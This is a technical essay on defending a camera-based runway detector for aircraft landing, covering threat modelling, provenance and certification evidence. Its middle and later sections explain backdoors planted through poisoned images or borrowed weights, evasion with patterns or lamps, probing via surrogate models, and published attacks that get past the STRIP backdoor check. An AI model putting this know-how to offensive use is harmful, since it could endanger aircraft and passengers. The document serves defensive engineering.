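# Defending AI components against attackers from design to operation, and making the case in certification

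## What an AI component is and what changes when an attacker is assumed

An AI component is a trained model, together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, that does one job inside a larger product such as an aircraft, a car or a medical device. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "AI/ML constituent" for much the same thing. In conventional software, a programmer writes out what the program must do with each kind of input. To build a model, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to those answers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other organisations, describes a model's behaviour as determined by data, rather than by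 instructions as in a classical algorithm. Engineers therefore learn what a model does mainly by testing it, and anyone who can influence the data can influence the behaviour.

An AI component seldom works alone. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to treat the model as one part among many and to work out what the whole product would do if that part failed.

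### The runway detector

Camera-assisted aircraft landing is one example. A forward-facing camera takes 10 images a second over a three-minute approach, 1,800 images in all. A detector takes one image at a time and returns a rectangle around the runway. Other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image, and a landing aid turns that position into guidance for the pilot. Researchers have already built much of this system. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets of runway images, reviews several such systems and concludes that landing by vision alone is technically feasible.

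The attraction is partly economic. According to *LARD* (2023), which introduced the first version of those datasets, aircraft can already land themselves, but the existing method is expensive to install and maintain and reduces how many landings an airport can handle per hour, so it is used only in bad weather. Some smaller airports don't have the equipment. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) studies a camera-based system for those airports.

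Developers specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which an AI component is supposed to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines one for runway detection: the aircraft is inside a set cone of distances and angles for one runway only, the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, and the landing takes place in daylight and clear weather. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 LARD training images checked against this domain, about 64%, fell inside it. An attacker can act inside or outside the domain.

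The harm depends on how the output is wrong. If the detector returns no rectangle, the landing aid stops giving guidance and the pilot knows it. A rectangle in the wrong place is worse, because the guidance continues and looks normal. Three kilometres from the runway, a one-degree error in direction is a sideways error of about 52 metres, more than the width of most runways. The detector might also put its rectangle around a taxiway or a straight road.

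The fallback is the simpler function or human action that takes over when the component should not be trusted. Here it is the pilot, who goes around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing away and trying again. That works only if somebody notices the error while the aircraft still has enough height. Going around also uses fuel and time, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt an airport may be satisfied with forcing repeated go-arounds.

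### The lifecycle and the attacks on it

A component passes through a series of stages between the first requirements and its retirement, and attackers have different openings at each of them.

Evasion means changing the input of a finished model so that its output is wrong. EASA describes the attacker as looking for small input changes that cause large changes in the output. An attack on the runway detector could use a printed pattern beside the runway, a light pointed at the camera, or image data altered between the camera and the model. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to such attacks among the significant challenges for deep-learning runway detectors.

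Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data, or a pre-trained model that the developer starts from, so that the finished model misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A detector with a backdoor might place its rectangle correctly on every test image but shift it to the left whenever a certain painted symbol is near the runway. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and then, perhaps years later, to show the trigger.

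Probing, which EASA calls an "oracle" attack, means sending a model chosen inputs and observing the outputs to learn how it works. The developer may lose intellectual property this way, but EASA worries more that the attacker learns how to design more harmful attacks. The attacker may not even need the real detector to develop an attack. If the developer builds on a publicly known parent model, according to NCSC, an attacker can train a surrogate from the same parent, develop an attack on the surrogate, and use it against the victim's model.

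| Stage | What happens to the runway detector | Openings for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers set the operational design domain and the accuracy that the landing aid needs | No model exists yet, though published design details help later attacks |
| Data collection | The developer gathers approach images, and people mark the runway in each | Poisoning of the images or of the marks |
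| Training | An algorithm fits the model, often starting from one that somebody else trained | Poisoning through the borrowed model; planting a backdoor |
| Testing | Engineers measure errors on images they kept out of training | A backdoor stays hidden unless a test image contains its trigger |
| Release | The developer freezes the model and installs it on aircraft hardware | Tampering with the stored model, as with any software |
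| Operation | The detector processes 1,800 images per approach | Evasion; showing a backdoor's trigger; probing |
| Update | The developer retrains on images from service | Poisoning, for instance with scenes that an attacker staged for the cameras |
| Retirement | The operator withdraws the hardware | Probing of discarded units to prepare attacks on their successors |

### Safety, security and the two kinds of certificate

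Safety engineering deals with harm that nobody intends, from worn parts, bad weather or honest mistakes, while security deals with harm that somebody intends. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a landing aid that gives a wrong position close to the ground. A threat is a hostile act that could create such a condition, such as placing a printed pattern beside the runway to mislead the landing aid. Dirt on the lens can lead to the same hazard, but it is not a threat because nobody put it there to cause harm.

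People in the two disciplines have often worked separately. Delseny and colleagues, for example, left cybersecurity outside their scope. Aviation rules connect the disciplines because regulators care about attacks that endanger a flight. EASA refers to "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the ground and on board. That phrase fits an intruder on a data link better than it fits a person with a printed pattern, who sends the model a false picture through a camera that is working as intended.

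Certification is the formal approval of a product, by an authority or assessor, against stated requirements. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* describes the procedure for aircraft, in which the authority (EASA in Europe, the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States) grants a type certificate only after it has reviewed and accepted the evidence about the design. Good accuracy is not enough for approval. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must trace each function to a documented requirement and evaluate what the software does with invalid inputs or degraded sensor data.

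A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee. For a model f, one image x and a limit ε on the size of a change, it guarantees that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε. For a detector, "equal" would normally mean that the rectangle moves by no more than a set tolerance. *LARD 2.0* mentions work by Kouvaros and others who used formal verification to obtain guarantees for networks that estimate an aircraft's position and orientation. Such a guarantee covers one model and one kind of change up to one limit. An authority may accept it as evidence, but it is not an approval, and it does not cover a pattern that changes the image by more than ε.

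### Once in a billion images

Suppose that the detector fails on a certain set of inputs, F, and that weather, light, dirt, traffic on the ground and other conditions that nobody arranges produce a member of F once in a billion images. With 1,800 images per approach, the expected number of failures is 1.8 in a million approaches, so at most about one approach in 556,000 contains any. Consecutive images resemble each other, so failures may well come in runs, in which case fewer approaches contain a failure but each failure lasts longer. A single bad image takes up only a tenth of a second, and downstream software can smooth it away. Because failures are rare and isolated ones can be smoothed away, the component is very good when its inputs arise by chance.

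An attacker who can produce one member of F can present it more often than it would occur naturally. If P is the probability distribution of natural images, the measured failure rate is P(F), here 10⁻⁹. The attacker replaces P with his own distribution Q, so the relevant failure rate becomes Q(F), which P(F) does not limit. If he can present the input whenever he likes, he can raise the failure rate to 1, a billionfold increase, without any change to the detector. An attack can succeed even if P(F) is zero, because an attacker can create inputs that never occur naturally. A pattern beside the runway also stays in view. If it remains effective for one minute, it spoils 600 images in a row, and smoothing out isolated errors will not repair them.

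More ordinary testing does not help. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion, engineers would need to test about three billion independent images without a failure. Collecting them would take about 1.7 million approaches, or more than nine years of continuous recording. Passing a test set as large as LARD's training set (12,212 images) without error would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 4,000. The failure rate in the thought experiment is therefore too low to measure directly, and even if it could be measured, it would still describe the wrong distribution.

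An attacker searches for conditions that make the component fail, rather than sampling conditions as a test does. Engineers can search this way too. Shoouri and colleagues proposed the tool Breach to look for counterexamples, conditions under which a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58 violates the landing specifications, instead of waiting for random landings to go wrong. How long such a search takes depends on the system and on what the searcher knows about it, and has little to do with how rarely the failure occurs naturally. Every aircraft in a fleet may carry the same model, so an attack found once may work against all of them, whereas a chance failure on one aircraft usually doesn't affect the others.

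The argument assumes that the attacker can produce the input, which may be difficult. Some members of F may exist only as exact values of single pixels, which nobody can create with paint seen from three kilometres away, though a person with access to the image data could. The detector's security therefore depends on who can produce which inputs, which no collection of natural images can show. A high natural failure rate is still evidence of weakness, because a detector that misses one runway in ten on ordinary days gives an attacker many easy openings, but a low rate is not evidence that the detector would resist an attack.

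Sun glare is a harder case. On a clear evening, low sun behind a runway floods the camera with light, and the detector puts its rectangle on a bright strip of grass. Suppose an attacker with a strong lamp could produce nearly the same image. The model would make the same error, and nobody could tell from the image whether the sun or an attacker had caused it. The operational design domain doesn't help much either, because the evening fits its conditions of "clear daylight and no fog".

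Engineers can calculate the sun's position from the date, the hour and the runway's heading, so they can work out how many approaches a year will meet the glare, collect images of it and, if necessary, exclude those hours. They cannot predict the lamp this way, because its owner switches it on when an aircraft is low, and can move it or change its colour if the developer retrains the model on images of it. A failure rate can therefore account for glare but not for the lamp. That rate no longer holds for glare, however, once somebody exploits it. A person who has discovered that the detector fails at a certain sun angle can attack with an entirely natural input by making an aircraft arrive at that hour, for instance by delaying its departure.

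The distinction hardly matters to the pilot, who should go around in either case, but it matters afterwards to the operator. The operator can restrict the hours of use after glare, but has to expect someone to use the lamp again, perhaps at another airport. NCSC therefore asks developers to consider what would happen if the error rate spiked because of an attack, unfamiliar inputs or gradual drift in the data. It also asks how they would find out, since they cannot rely on the model to detect this itself.

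A developer usually makes claims to an authority through an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product has a stated property such as safety. For the runway detector, a case based only on failure rates from natural images would not cover situations where an attacker can choose the image.

EASA draws a similar lesson for aviation in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet a rule; EASA (2026) has since put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment. The agency notes that the security of these applications is still being studied and that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It infers that the initial protection of an AI application "may degrade more rapidly" than that of standard aviation technology. The runway detector's protection can degrade even though its parameters stay fixed after release,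 because attackers keep learning. EASA therefore wants developers to design for unforeseen attacks, so that the system is resilient and capable of "failing safely and securely". For the detector, failing safely would mean that the landing aid tells the pilot it is withdrawing its guidance, early enough for the pilot to go around.

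## Threat modelling at design time

A threat model records what in a product is worth attacking, which attacker classes could attack it, what routes they could use and what harm they could do. An attacker class is a stated combination of goal, knowledge, access and resources, for example a person outside the airport fence who has a strong lamp, knows nothing about the detector and wants to force go-arounds. Developers write the threat model during design because some choices are hard to change later, such as who supplies the training images or how the rectangle travels from the detector to the landing aid.

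Engineers begin by listing the assets, meaning anything an attacker would gain from stealing or corrupting. They state the security property each asset needs and work out how somebody could break it. Then they identify which classes of attacker could do so, and rate the harm and the feasibility. For the runway detector, the first part might produce the following list.

| Asset | Property it needs | How an attacker could break it |
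|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Each shows a real approach, unchanged since the camera took it | Altering or inserting images at the supplier |
| Labels (the rectangles that people draw) | Only authorised staff set them, and each encloses the runway | Shifting the rectangle in some images |
| Pre-trained weights (parameters from a model that somebody else trained) | They come from the named source and hide no extra behaviour | Publishing a version with a backdoor |
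| Trained model | The installed parameters are the ones that engineers tested, and outsiders cannot read them | Swapping the file, or reading it from a discarded unit |
| Inputs in flight | The image reaches the model unchanged, and the scene contains nothing arranged to mislead | A printed pattern, a lamp, or interference between camera and model |
| Outputs | The landing aid receives the detector's own rectangle, on time | Changing the rectangle on its way, or slowing the computation |
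| Update channel | Only the developer can send a new model | Stealing the secret key that marks a file as genuine |

### STRIDE-AI: from failures to threats

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a widely used threat modelling method for conventional software. Its name is an acronym of six threats, each of which breaks one security property. Spoofing (posing as somebody else) breaks authenticity, tampering breaks integrity, and repudiation (denying an action afterwards) breaks non-repudiation. Information disclosure breaks confidentiality, denial of service breaks availability, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights) breaks authorisation. Analysts usually draw a diagram of a system's processes, data stores and data flows, then check each element against the six threats.

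*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts this method to machine learning. It starts from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used to work out how each mechanical or electronic part could stop doing its job and what would follow. Mauri and Damiani apply the same analysis to data. In their account, labelled data fails when enough items go missing, enough false items are added, or enough labels change. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, is more fragile, because modifying a single item may raise the measured error enough to end training early.

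From each failure, the analyst infers the property whose loss would allow it, and from that property the threat. For example, labelled data needs integrity and authenticity, so the threats to examine are tampering and spoofing. These steps don't require knowledge of any particular attack. The failure analysis is also useful to safety engineers, because an annotator can draw the same wrong bounding box out of fatigue or in return for a bribe.

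Mauri and Damiani work through the case of a solar-energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a logger card, which signs them digitally. The company's platform then adds labels and sends the data on for training. The analysts draw a tree of the ways to tamper with this training data. They can delete the branch for injecting readings that did not come from the company, because such readings would lack the card's signature. They have to keep the other branch, for changing the labels on genuine readings, because the platform adds the labels after the card has signed the data.

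The runway detector has the same gap. If the cameras sign every image, the developer can detect later changes to an image. But people draw the rectangles weeks afterwards, so the camera's signature does not cover them. A developer who listed "training data" as one asset could easily have marked all of it as signed.

Some of the definitions in *STRIDE-AI* fit a camera badly, so the developer of a landing aid has to rewrite them. Mauri and Damiani define authorisation as the property that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model. The runway detector can never have this property, since anyone who puts an object in the camera's view presents an input. They define confidentiality as the property that using the model exposes nothing except its input and output, and they make this precise for training data. Let F be a model trained on a set f, and F′ a model trained on f − {e} + {r},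 where a random entry r replaces one entry e. The training set is confidential if an observer of F can infer no more about e than an observer of F′ can. A detector could meet the definition of confidentiality and still be open to probing, because many probing attacks need only inputs and outputs.

The method also depends on the analyst's judgement. Mauri and Damiani's general table lists four properties for raw data but omits integrity, although the same row includes attackers who stealthily modify raw data. They do include integrity for raw data when they map the solar-energy case. A developer who copied the general table would have had no entry for tampering with raw images.

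Mauri and Damiani rate threats with DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability out of ten each and averages the results. Spoofing of the solar training data scores 4.0 and tampering 4.4, both "medium risk". They warn that DREAD can produce inconsistent results because the scores are subjective, and they reserve it for quick preliminary assessments. Averaging is also a problem for a landing aid, because a threat with 10 for damage and 2 for everything else averages 3.6 and would rank below both solar threats even if it could cause a crash. Harm and feasibility should therefore stay in separate columns.

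### Architectural risk analysis

A year before *STRIDE-AI*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), which starts from the system's design. It divides a generic machine-learning system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It attaches 78 risks to these components and to the system as a whole, and picks out ten as the most important. To use the list, engineers match the parts of their system to the nine components, as the paper does for Google's translation model, and consider the risks attached to each.

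Several of the top ten risks involve no attacker. Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, is an ordinary engineering fault, and so is work that nobody can reproduce. McGraw and colleagues include such faults because attackers can exploit them, and they describe overfit models as "particularly easy to attack". They also warn that many image formats lose detail in compression. Suppose the developer trained the runway detector on compressed images, but the aircraft's camera delivers uncompressed ones. An analyst who follows *STRIDE-AI* and looks for a broken security property might find nothing wrong, because nobody has changed anything without permission. An analyst who used the architectural list would at least ask whether the encoding affects the model.

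The list is easier to start with and covers more kinds of weakness, but *STRIDE-AI* shows more clearly how each threat was derived from an asset, so a later reviewer can follow and dispute the reasoning. McGraw and colleagues offer their list as a baseline and accept that every design should have its own analysis. The list describes a generic system, so the developer of a landing aid still has to decide who could exploit each risk and how.

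Practitioners have since added catalogues of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ThreatFinderAI, a 2024 tool that uses both to build graphs of possible attacks. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), teams who test AI systems by attacking them often do little practical threat modelling. The paper recommends that they work from profiles of attackers, based on threat intelligence and data from the running system, and update these profiles frequently.

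Language models now do part of the drafting. In *TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method for distributed organisations, they read documents, propose STRIDE threats and sketch attack trees, but their output is provisional until a person reviews it, and people make the final severity ratings. This caution seems justified. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that when sorting threats into STRIDE categories, even models with reasonable overall scores sometimes invented categories, cited nonexistent references, or gave explanations that contradicted the category they chose.

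### Describing the attacker

"A hacker" is too vague an entry for a threat model, because engineers cannot derive a requirement from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy with more exact terms. The latest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is a November 2026 draft, Special Publication 2400-102, open for comment until 18 December 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the new term to an executive order of September 2026.

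In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which act on their own through other software. The runway detector takes no actions. It belongs to what the previous edition calls predictive AI, for which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe each dimension in detail.

Attacks on predictive systems can be classified by stage, either training or deployment, and by the attacker's goal. The three goals are an availability breakdown, where the runway detector might produce no rectangle; an integrity violation, where it might draw one around a taxiway; and a privacy compromise, where the attacker learns about the training data or the model. Availability includes timing. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker chooses inputs that make the model compute for longer. The runway detector has a tenth of a second for each image, so a correct rectangle that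 arrives half a second late is five images old.

The attacker's capabilities are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs in operation or the source code, and the ability to query the model and see its answers. A further entry, "label limit", records whether the attacker can also set the labels of the images they alter. Backdoor attacks are less feasible because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, they are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and operational inputs.

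An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from black-box, meaning little or none, to white-box, which covers the training data, the design and the settings. Grey-box covers everything between, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. Few attackers have full knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that testers assume it to see how well a system withstands the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks also includes attacks by someone who knows the defences.

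Neither edition makes resources a separate dimension. A teenager with a laser pointer and an intelligence service with a motorised tracking lamp could have the same stage, goal, capability and knowledge, but only the intelligence service is likely to hold a beam on a moving camera for a minute. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* includes resources in its attacker profiles, and so does the register below. The 2025 edition also leaves ordinary cyberattacks, such as breaking into the developer's network, to other taxonomies. A developer needs both kinds of taxonomy, because an intruder who can replace the model file does not need a printed pattern to fool the model.

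### A threat register for the runway detector

The developer records the results in a table called a threat register. The entries here are illustrative, and a real developer would base the ratings on its own design and airports. High harm means wrong guidance close to the ground without a warning, and medium harm means a forced go-around. Feasibility is high if an attack requires only things anyone can buy, medium if it requires a position of trust or special skill, and low if it requires several separate protections to fail.

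| Threat | Attacker class | Harm and feasibility | Prevention requirement | Detection requirement | Written assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects or light placed near a runway | Operation stage; wants a wrong rectangle or a go-around; controls part of the scene; any level of knowledge; modest budget | High harm; medium feasibility | The rectangle stays within tolerance for stated sizes of pattern and strengths of light | The pilot gets a warning within two seconds of the rectangle leaving the runway | The airport finds any large foreign object in the camera's view within a day |
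| Altered images from a data supplier | Training stage; wants a backdoor; employee of the supplier or intruder; controls images and perhaps labels; later needs access to a runway's surroundings | High harm; medium feasibility | Cameras sign images, and the developer's own staff draw the rectangles | Staff inspect a random sample of every delivery | A working backdoor needs at least 1% of the training images |
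| A purchased unit used for probing | Operation or retirement stage; wants to prepare another attack; can send queries for months; may extract the parameters | No direct harm; high feasibility | The unit gives out only the rectangle, and no other defence relies on secrecy | Operators report lost and resold units by serial number | From the first sale, some attacker knows the model completely |
| A compromised update | Update stage; wants a faulty model in the whole fleet; insider or well-funded intruder; controls the parameters | High harm on many aircraft; low feasibility | Two people approve each release, and aircraft refuse unsigned files | Maintenance staff compare the installed file with the tested one and replay stored approaches | No attacker controls both the build system and the stored approaches |
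| A backdoor in borrowed pre-trained weights | Training stage; wants a backdoor in every product built on the weights; publisher or intruder; may not know that the runway detector exists | High harm; low feasibility | The developer uses only weights with a documented origin | Engineers search the finished model for triggers before release | Further training on runway images does not remove a backdoor |

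Later in the design, engineers use the requirements to plan hardening before release and monitoring in operation. The requirements need numbers that engineers can justify. At 60 metres per second on a three-degree descent, an aircraft loses about 3 metres of height every second, so a two-second delay in the warning spans 20 images and about 6 metres of descent. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how low the landing aid may guide the aircraft before the pilot has to see the runway himself.

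The rows also affect each other. An attacker can use what he learns from probing a purchased unit to design a better pattern, which raises the feasibility of the attack in the first row. A developer who rated each row separately might leave probing until last, because probing alone harms nobody. The assumption about probing is pessimistic because of this link between the rows, and it means the developer must test against printed patterns designed with white-box knowledge, even if the people most likely to try one know nothing about the model.

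The assumption about the data supplier determines how much inspection is enough. If 1% of the images in a training set the size of LARD's (12,212 images) were altered, there would be 122 altered images. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%, which would be enough to detect the tampering if inspectors recognised every altered image. If 12 altered images were enough to plant a backdoor, a sample of 300 would include one only about a quarter of the time, and inspectors would need to look at about 2,700 images to get back to 95%. Inspectors may also fail to recognise altered images. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the altered images have correct labels, so redrawing the rectangles would not expose them.

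### Attacks that nobody has listed

A threat model that lists only known attacks will miss any new one that a capable attacker invents. The catalogues have this weakness almost by definition, and NIST's 2025 edition states that it is not meant to be exhaustive. This is less of a problem for *STRIDE-AI*, where the analyst reasons from failures and properties. Even so, in the last step of the process that Mauri and Damiani adopt, the analyst asks whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable, and may easily drop a threat that has no known attack behind it.

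A defender of threat modelling can reply that it produces written assumptions as well as a list of attacks, and that these assumptions make the developer's claim conditional. If the five assumptions hold and the product meets the requirements, the listed attacker classes should not be able to cause the listed harm. Anyone who doubts the claim can look for a false assumption, even without expertise in machine learning. For example, an airport manager might point out that a camera three kilometres from the runway looks over farmland beyond the fence, where airport staff do not patrol. The assumption that staff will find a foreign object within a day is then wrong, and the developer can correct it before an attacker exploits it.

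The reply works for assumptions that somebody has written down, but people also rely on things they have never thought to question. Suppose a maintenance technician turns the camera sideways by one degree. No image, label or file has changed, and the detector still draws its rectangle exactly around the runway, but the landing aid calculates a position that is off to one side. The camera's mounting appears in neither the five assumptions nor the list of assets. Reading the register more carefully would not reveal the omission, so somebody with different experience, perhaps a mechanic, would have to notice it.

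Research on what threat models miss has mainly covered conventional software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and others, who concluded that STRIDE takes a relatively long time and that analysts using it tend to overlook threats. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) observe that earlier experiments were inconclusive on some measures, which left practitioners with little evidence for choosing a technique. Their own experiment compared productivity and precision. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, so it does not measure how many threats a team misses.

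The number of threats a team documents is a poor measure of how complete its analysis is. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, and a team using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, documented 13. The researchers found no incorrect threats in either list, but they marked 15 of the 27 as having too little information, which left 12 usable threats against eSTRIDE's 13. With only one team per method, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

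Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested consistency more directly, and on a system that contains AI. They applied three methods to the same product, which reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports using language models, and compared the results with the OWASP Top 10, a list of common threats to such models. The methods found different threats, and all gave limited support for threats from the software supply chain and for security problems that involve human behaviour. The study covers only one product, which is very different from a landing aid. But the supplier's images and the borrowed weights are both supply-chain threats, so the developer of the runway detector has reason to give those rows extra attention and not rely on one method to find such threats.

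To measure completeness, researchers need to know what there was to find. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses software with known vulnerabilities and counts how many of them each tool's threats cover. A newer tool, ThreMoLIA, covered substantially more than an established one built on STRIDE, although the test involved only two applications and ignored irrelevant threats. This method is better than comparing one expert's list with another's, but like the OWASP comparison, it measures coverage of known weaknesses, and the objection concerns unknown ones. None of the studies described here tried a more direct test, which would be to put a threat model away for five years and then count the published attacks that fell outside both its rows and its assumptions.

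Without such evidence, a developer cannot quantify what the register omits. The developer can rely less on the register by basing some requirements on the harm instead of on a particular attack. For example, the landing aid could withdraw its guidance whenever the position it calculates from the camera differs from the satellite-navigation position by more than a set distance. This rule could catch the turned camera even if nobody had thought of that attack, and each alarm would give the developer a reason to revise the register. It would not catch an error smaller than the set distance, or an attacker who also interferes with satellite navigation at the same time, so both belong in the column of written assumptions.

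## Hardening the component before release

Hardening consists of the measures a developer takes before release to make an attack harder or to limit its effect. For the runway detector, these measures must meet the prevention requirements in the threat register. The evidence ranges from a valid signature on a file to a mathematical proof about a single image, and an assessor needs to know which attacks each piece of evidence does not cover.

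### Provenance of data and models

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Its basic tool is the hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one pixel in a training image changes its hash, and with modern methods nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. But a hash does not identify anyone, and an attacker who replaces a file can also replace the hash stored beside it. The publisher therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, supports this signing and also records signers and signatures in a log, where the real owner of an identity can notice a signature they never made.

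The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies the same idea to a whole directory of model files. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signatures when a model is downloaded for use is still a manual step. Because a signature gives no protection unless it is checked, the threat register requires the aircraft itself to refuse unsigned files.

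A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For the landing aid it would name the batches of images, the borrowed weights, the labelling software and the version of each. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a customer can use such a list to find every product that contains a vulnerable part, but the list doesn't show which tools produced a change or whether a person reviewed the change. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the list also doesn't prove how a part reached the customer. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, adds a record of the source and the build environment, but this record doesn't cover distribution either.

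The developer has to decide which parts of the release to sign. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the surrounding templates and metadata. Signing the entire release and checking all of it when the model runs prevents the attack. The runway detector's release, for example, might include a small settings file that sets how the software crops each image. An attacker who changed the crop by 50 pixels would move every rectangle relative to the real scene without touching the weights.

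Compression creates another gap, because the file that runs is no longer the file that somebody signed. Developers often compress a model to fit small hardware by storing each parameter with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it under the paper's protocol and compare the results. For four repositories that disclosed their main inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

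Their figures are for language models, but the developer of a landing aid may well compress its model too. The developer controls both the training and the compression, so it can sign the compressed file, run the final tests on that file, and keep records good enough for a second team to rebuild it.

All this evidence concerns changes made after signing. If an employee of the image supplier adds a trigger before the supplier signs the delivery, the signature will still be valid. Provenance also does not protect against a printed pattern or a lamp, since neither changes a file.

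### Checks for poisoning and backdoors

Because a signed file may already contain a backdoor, the developer also has to examine the images and the model. One of the best-known checks is STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built on a weakness of simple backdoors. A trigger that works on any image must overpower everything else in the picture, so the model's answer stays the same even when somebody changes the rest of the picture drastically. The check has five steps:

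1. Make N copies of the image under test.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the model on every blended copy and record the probability it gives to each possible class.
4. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is.
5. Flag the original image if the entropy is below a threshold.

If y(n,i) is the probability that the model gives to class i for blended copy n, the average entropy is H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y(n,i) · log₂ y(n,i). With ten classes, H is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one class for every copy, and about 3.3 when it gives every class the same probability. An ordinary picture of a ship blended with a picture of a dog should spread the probability over several classes and give a high H. If the ship picture contains a trigger for "horse", the model gives "horse" a probability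 near 1 for every blend, and H is close to 0. H measures the uncertainty about each copy and ignores whether the copies agree with each other, so if the model gave a probability near 1 to a different class for each blend, H would also be near 0 and STRIP would raise a false alarm.

The defender sets the threshold without seeing a trigger, by measuring H on clean images and choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30 in one experiment. A false alarm rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28, and the check caught all 2,000 images with a trigger. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, the check missed 1.85% of the images with a trigger at the same false alarm rate. With ten copies per image, the check added about 6.1 milliseconds to a run that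 took 4.6 milliseconds. A detector with a tenth of a second per image might have time for this, although its images are much larger.

A developer who holds the training images can run STRIP on them before release, although Gao and colleagues designed it for use during operation and EASA also suggests using it then. Suppose 122 of 12,212 images contain a trigger and STRIP works as well as it did on CIFAR-10. It would flag those 122 and about 121 clean ones, so inspectors would look at roughly 240 images instead of all 12,212.

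That supposition is optimistic for a runway detector, which returns a rectangle. Measuring how far the rectangle moves between blended copies would expose a trigger that always pulls it to the same corner of the image. It would probably miss a backdoor that shifts the rectangle slightly to the left of the real runway, because the rectangle's position still depends on where the runway is. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, warn that defences that work for whole-image classifiers do not automatically carry over to object detectors.

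Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes of image. On a landing aid, that could mean a symbol that misleads the detector only at one airport. Later attacks have found other ways past it:

- *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack designed around STRIP that the check could not filter out.
- *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) found the same for triggers made of natural image features.
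- STRIP failed against triggers made separately for each image in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026).
- In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), it could not reliably recognise a backdoor planted with correctly labelled images.

The researchers who reported these results were each presenting a new attack and had good reason to show it succeeding. Still, the attacks differ so much that tuning the threshold is unlikely to stop them all.

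Other checks examine the training data or the model itself. Some use the values inside the network to look for a small group of training images that the model processes differently from the rest. Trigger inversion searches for the smallest change that would force a given output on any image. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many of the classical tools work against a patch that the attacker reuses from image to image, but work less well when the trigger varies with the image. Large triggers and those spread over the whole image can also defeat trigger inversion.

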